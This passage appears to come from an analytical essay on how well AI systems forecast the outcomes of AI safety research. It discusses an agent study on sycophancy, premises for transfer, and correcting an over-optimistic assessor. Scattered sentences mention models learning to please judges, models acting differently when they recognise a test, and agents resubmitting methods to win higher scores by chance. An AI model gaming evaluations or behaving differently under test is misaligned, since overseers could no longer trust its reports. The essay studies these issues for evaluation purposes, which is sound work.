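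The study has several of the features that make complete logs useful. The agents tried 1,601 methods, and the record includes the ones that failed. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper, without any results, that described the method and explained why it might work. The system froze this text before the agent saw the score, so hindsight could not affect the wording. A second AI system compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially, which makes it easier to separate an idea from its execution.

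The papers don't give probabilities, so a tester would have to show them to an AI assessor and ask it to estimate some. The test would be free of contamination only for models whose training data end before the study came out. There are also far fewer than 1,601 independent questions, because the agents read one another's results and built on them. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach.

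The agents' methods became both more complex and more successful over a run, so an assessor could score well just by preferring complicated descriptions. A tester should therefore compare only methods from the same stage of a run, where the link between complexity and success weakens or reverses. The tester should also remove the 26 cases in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

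The study's human baseline is smaller, but its proposals are more like the applications a funder receives. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on each, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner had each method carried out as written with three random seeds. The methods covered seven of the ten failures. For three of those seven, none of the researchers' methods both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A tester could ask an assessor how likely each method was to do both, although 30 questions are too few to tell which of two good forecasters is better. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks, and its runs might supply more outcomes for such a test.

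To test whether reductions hold in other models, the study took one of the leading methods for each of ten failures and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The reduction held in all ten cases. This is encouraging for the methods, but it can't be used to test an assessor, because one who always says "yes" would get a perfect score. A test would also need results for the weaker methods on larger models. The largest model in this comparison had only 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

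When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. This result is relevant to the running example because the invented team has only one test.

The same study shows how a method can pass its tests and still have an important fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. But the tests were small, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if each method were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all ten would lower it only about once in a thousand times.

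In another run, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The best sycophancy method from this run closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% without the restriction. The researchers then tested it with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents conversations to provoke sycophancy and a judge rates the worst behaviour. The novel method did worse on Petri than the ordinary one and barely better than no training at all. A correct forecast of its benchmark success would therefore have misled a developer who relied on it. Petri can also miss problems, because it tests only for failures that someone thought to ask about.

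### The argument for transfer

With so little direct evidence, someone who trusts an AI system's assessments of safety proposals is mostly relying on its record elsewhere. The argument has three premises:

1. The model forecasts ordinary research well.
2. Judging safety research draws on the same skill.
3. The model applies that skill when it assesses safety proposals.

The argument needs all three premises to be true. Someone who gives the first a 90% chance, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 80% if the first two are true should give the whole argument about 50%. If a premise is false, the assessments could still be accurate, but the record elsewhere would no longer be a reason to think so.

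The first premise rests on few outcomes, and the accuracy of the predictions varies widely between tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, GPT-6 Astra's predictions had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on a leaf-classification task. Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 0.39 to 0.94. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so some of this variation is chance, but an average across tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on the next one. A defender could narrow the premise to the kinds of research on which the model has a record. Opus 5.5 is already useful for choosing among changes to machine-learning programs. Bansal and colleagues estimate that, under simple assumptions, the idea it ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. This premise is also the easiest to strengthen, since ordinary research keeps producing outcomes to check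 predictions against.

Safety research may be too unlike ordinary research for the second premise to hold. A model can learn from thousands of papers how training methods affect benchmark scores, but far fewer papers study how a narrow change in training affects a model's other behaviour. The frontier models' near-chance results in *Alignment Forecasting* fit this worry, since similar models did much better on machine-learning programs. But the claim that a method will reduce a measured failure in a current model is an ordinary machine-learning prediction. The statistical model's AUC of 0.80 shows that such outcomes are at least partly predictable before training, so better prompts or extra training might bring out a skill that simple questions didn't. This reply works for claims about current models and, to some extent, other models, but not for claims about unmeasured failures, because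 a record of measured outcomes contains no examples of them.

The third premise could fail even if the model has the skill. Training often rewards answers that a judge likes, and the persuasion experiments suggest that readers are poor at noticing false claims. For example, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model in training reads an alignment proposal and writes a plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 then criticises the plan, using its "general research taste", as the prompt puts it. The critic sees the proposal and the plan but no experimental result, so the model in training may learn to write plans that sound right to an expert. A developer also has more to gain from a favourable view of its own safety methods than of someone's chemistry experiment. Finally, a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

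The best reply is to make the test and the real assessment as similar as possible by asking for a probability in both, using the same prompt, and mixing questions about safety methods with ordinary ones. Bansal and colleagues checked for one possible bias, whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, and found a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is somewhat reassuring, but those ideas concerned scores on machine-learning tasks, where no model had a reason to favour one answer.

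### Correcting an optimistic assessor

A record on safety proposals avoids most of this argument, at least for claims that can be checked against outcomes. Suppose the enthusiastic system has assessed many earlier proposals. It gave an 80% chance to 40 claims, and 20 of them came true. A funder can see from this how over-optimistic the system tends to be, and can read its next "80%" as 50%. On the 40 past claims, this correction would improve the Brier score from 0.34 to 0.25.

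The 50% figure is uncertain. With 20 successes in 40, the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%, and with five in ten, from 24% to 76%. A funder with a short record should therefore adjust the stated 80% only part of the way toward 50%. One simple method is to count the stated 80% as ten earlier claims, eight of which came true. Adding these to the real record gives 28 out of 50, or 56%, for the longer record and 13 out of 20, or 65%, for the shorter one.

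Splitting the record by kind of claim may change the correction considerably. Suppose the system also gave a 40% chance to 40 other claims, and the two groups break down like this.

| Kind of claim | Came true when the system said 80% | Came true when it said 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The method reduces the failure in present models | 16 of 24 (67%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| The reduction holds in other models | 4 of 16 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
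| No important failure goes unmeasured | No settled answers | No settled answers |
| All settled claims | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The system is too optimistic about claims on present models but can tell better methods from worse ones, so the funder should read "80%" as about 67%. Its forecasts for other models seem uninformative, because a quarter of those claims came true whichever probability it gave. For these claims, the funder should ignore the forecast and use 25%. The overall correction to 50% would be wrong for both groups. Both groups are small, however, and the system could have some skill on other models that 36 claims are too few to show.

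In *Alignment Forecasting*, poor calibration hid GPT-5.6 Sol's useful skill at ranking questions. When it received the four signals, its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the 0.17 from always predicting 22%. The statistical model scored 0.134 with only a slightly higher AUC, so most of the gap between the two probably comes from calibration. The researchers had fitted the statistical model to outcomes from 12 weaker models and other datasets, and it stayed well calibrated on the five stronger models. What someone learns from past outcomes can therefore carry over to new models, at least when the failures and the way of measuring them stay the same.

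### When the correction fails

A correction learned on one set of proposals can be badly wrong for another with a different base rate. In the record above, 30 of the 80 settled claims came true. The system gave 80% to 20 of those 30 and to 20 of the 50 false ones, so a funder would learn to read "80%" as 50%. Suppose a new programme funds more ambitious work, and only 30 of its 300 claims will come true. If the system distinguishes true claims from false ones as well as before, it will give 80% to 20 of the 30 true claims and 108 of the 270 false ones. Only 20 of those 128 claims, or 16%, will come true, so reading "80%" as 50% will still be far too optimistic. The funder can adjust for this if it can estimate the new base rate.

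Changing the model can have a similar effect. The calculation that gave a factor of 0.8 for correcting Opus 5.5's predicted changes gives about 0.6 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model in Bansal and colleagues' test. If a developer trains away the optimism, an estimate of 80% may become accurate, and a funder who still applies the old correction will then turn down good proposals.

Applicants can also undo the correction. Once they learn which phrases or plans lead the system to give a rating of 80%, those with weak proposals will start to include them, and fewer of the claims rated 80% will come true. A funder would need to keep checking the system's ratings against new outcomes to notice this.

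The record can't be used to correct claims about unmeasured failures, because it has no settled answers for them. A tester could instead count how often a later, broader test found a serious fault in a method that had passed the earlier ones. This would give an assessor a base rate for such faults, but the rate would be too low because it leaves out faults that the later tests also missed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose something similar as future work, training a forecaster to predict the failures of each new generation of models from what was known about the previous one.
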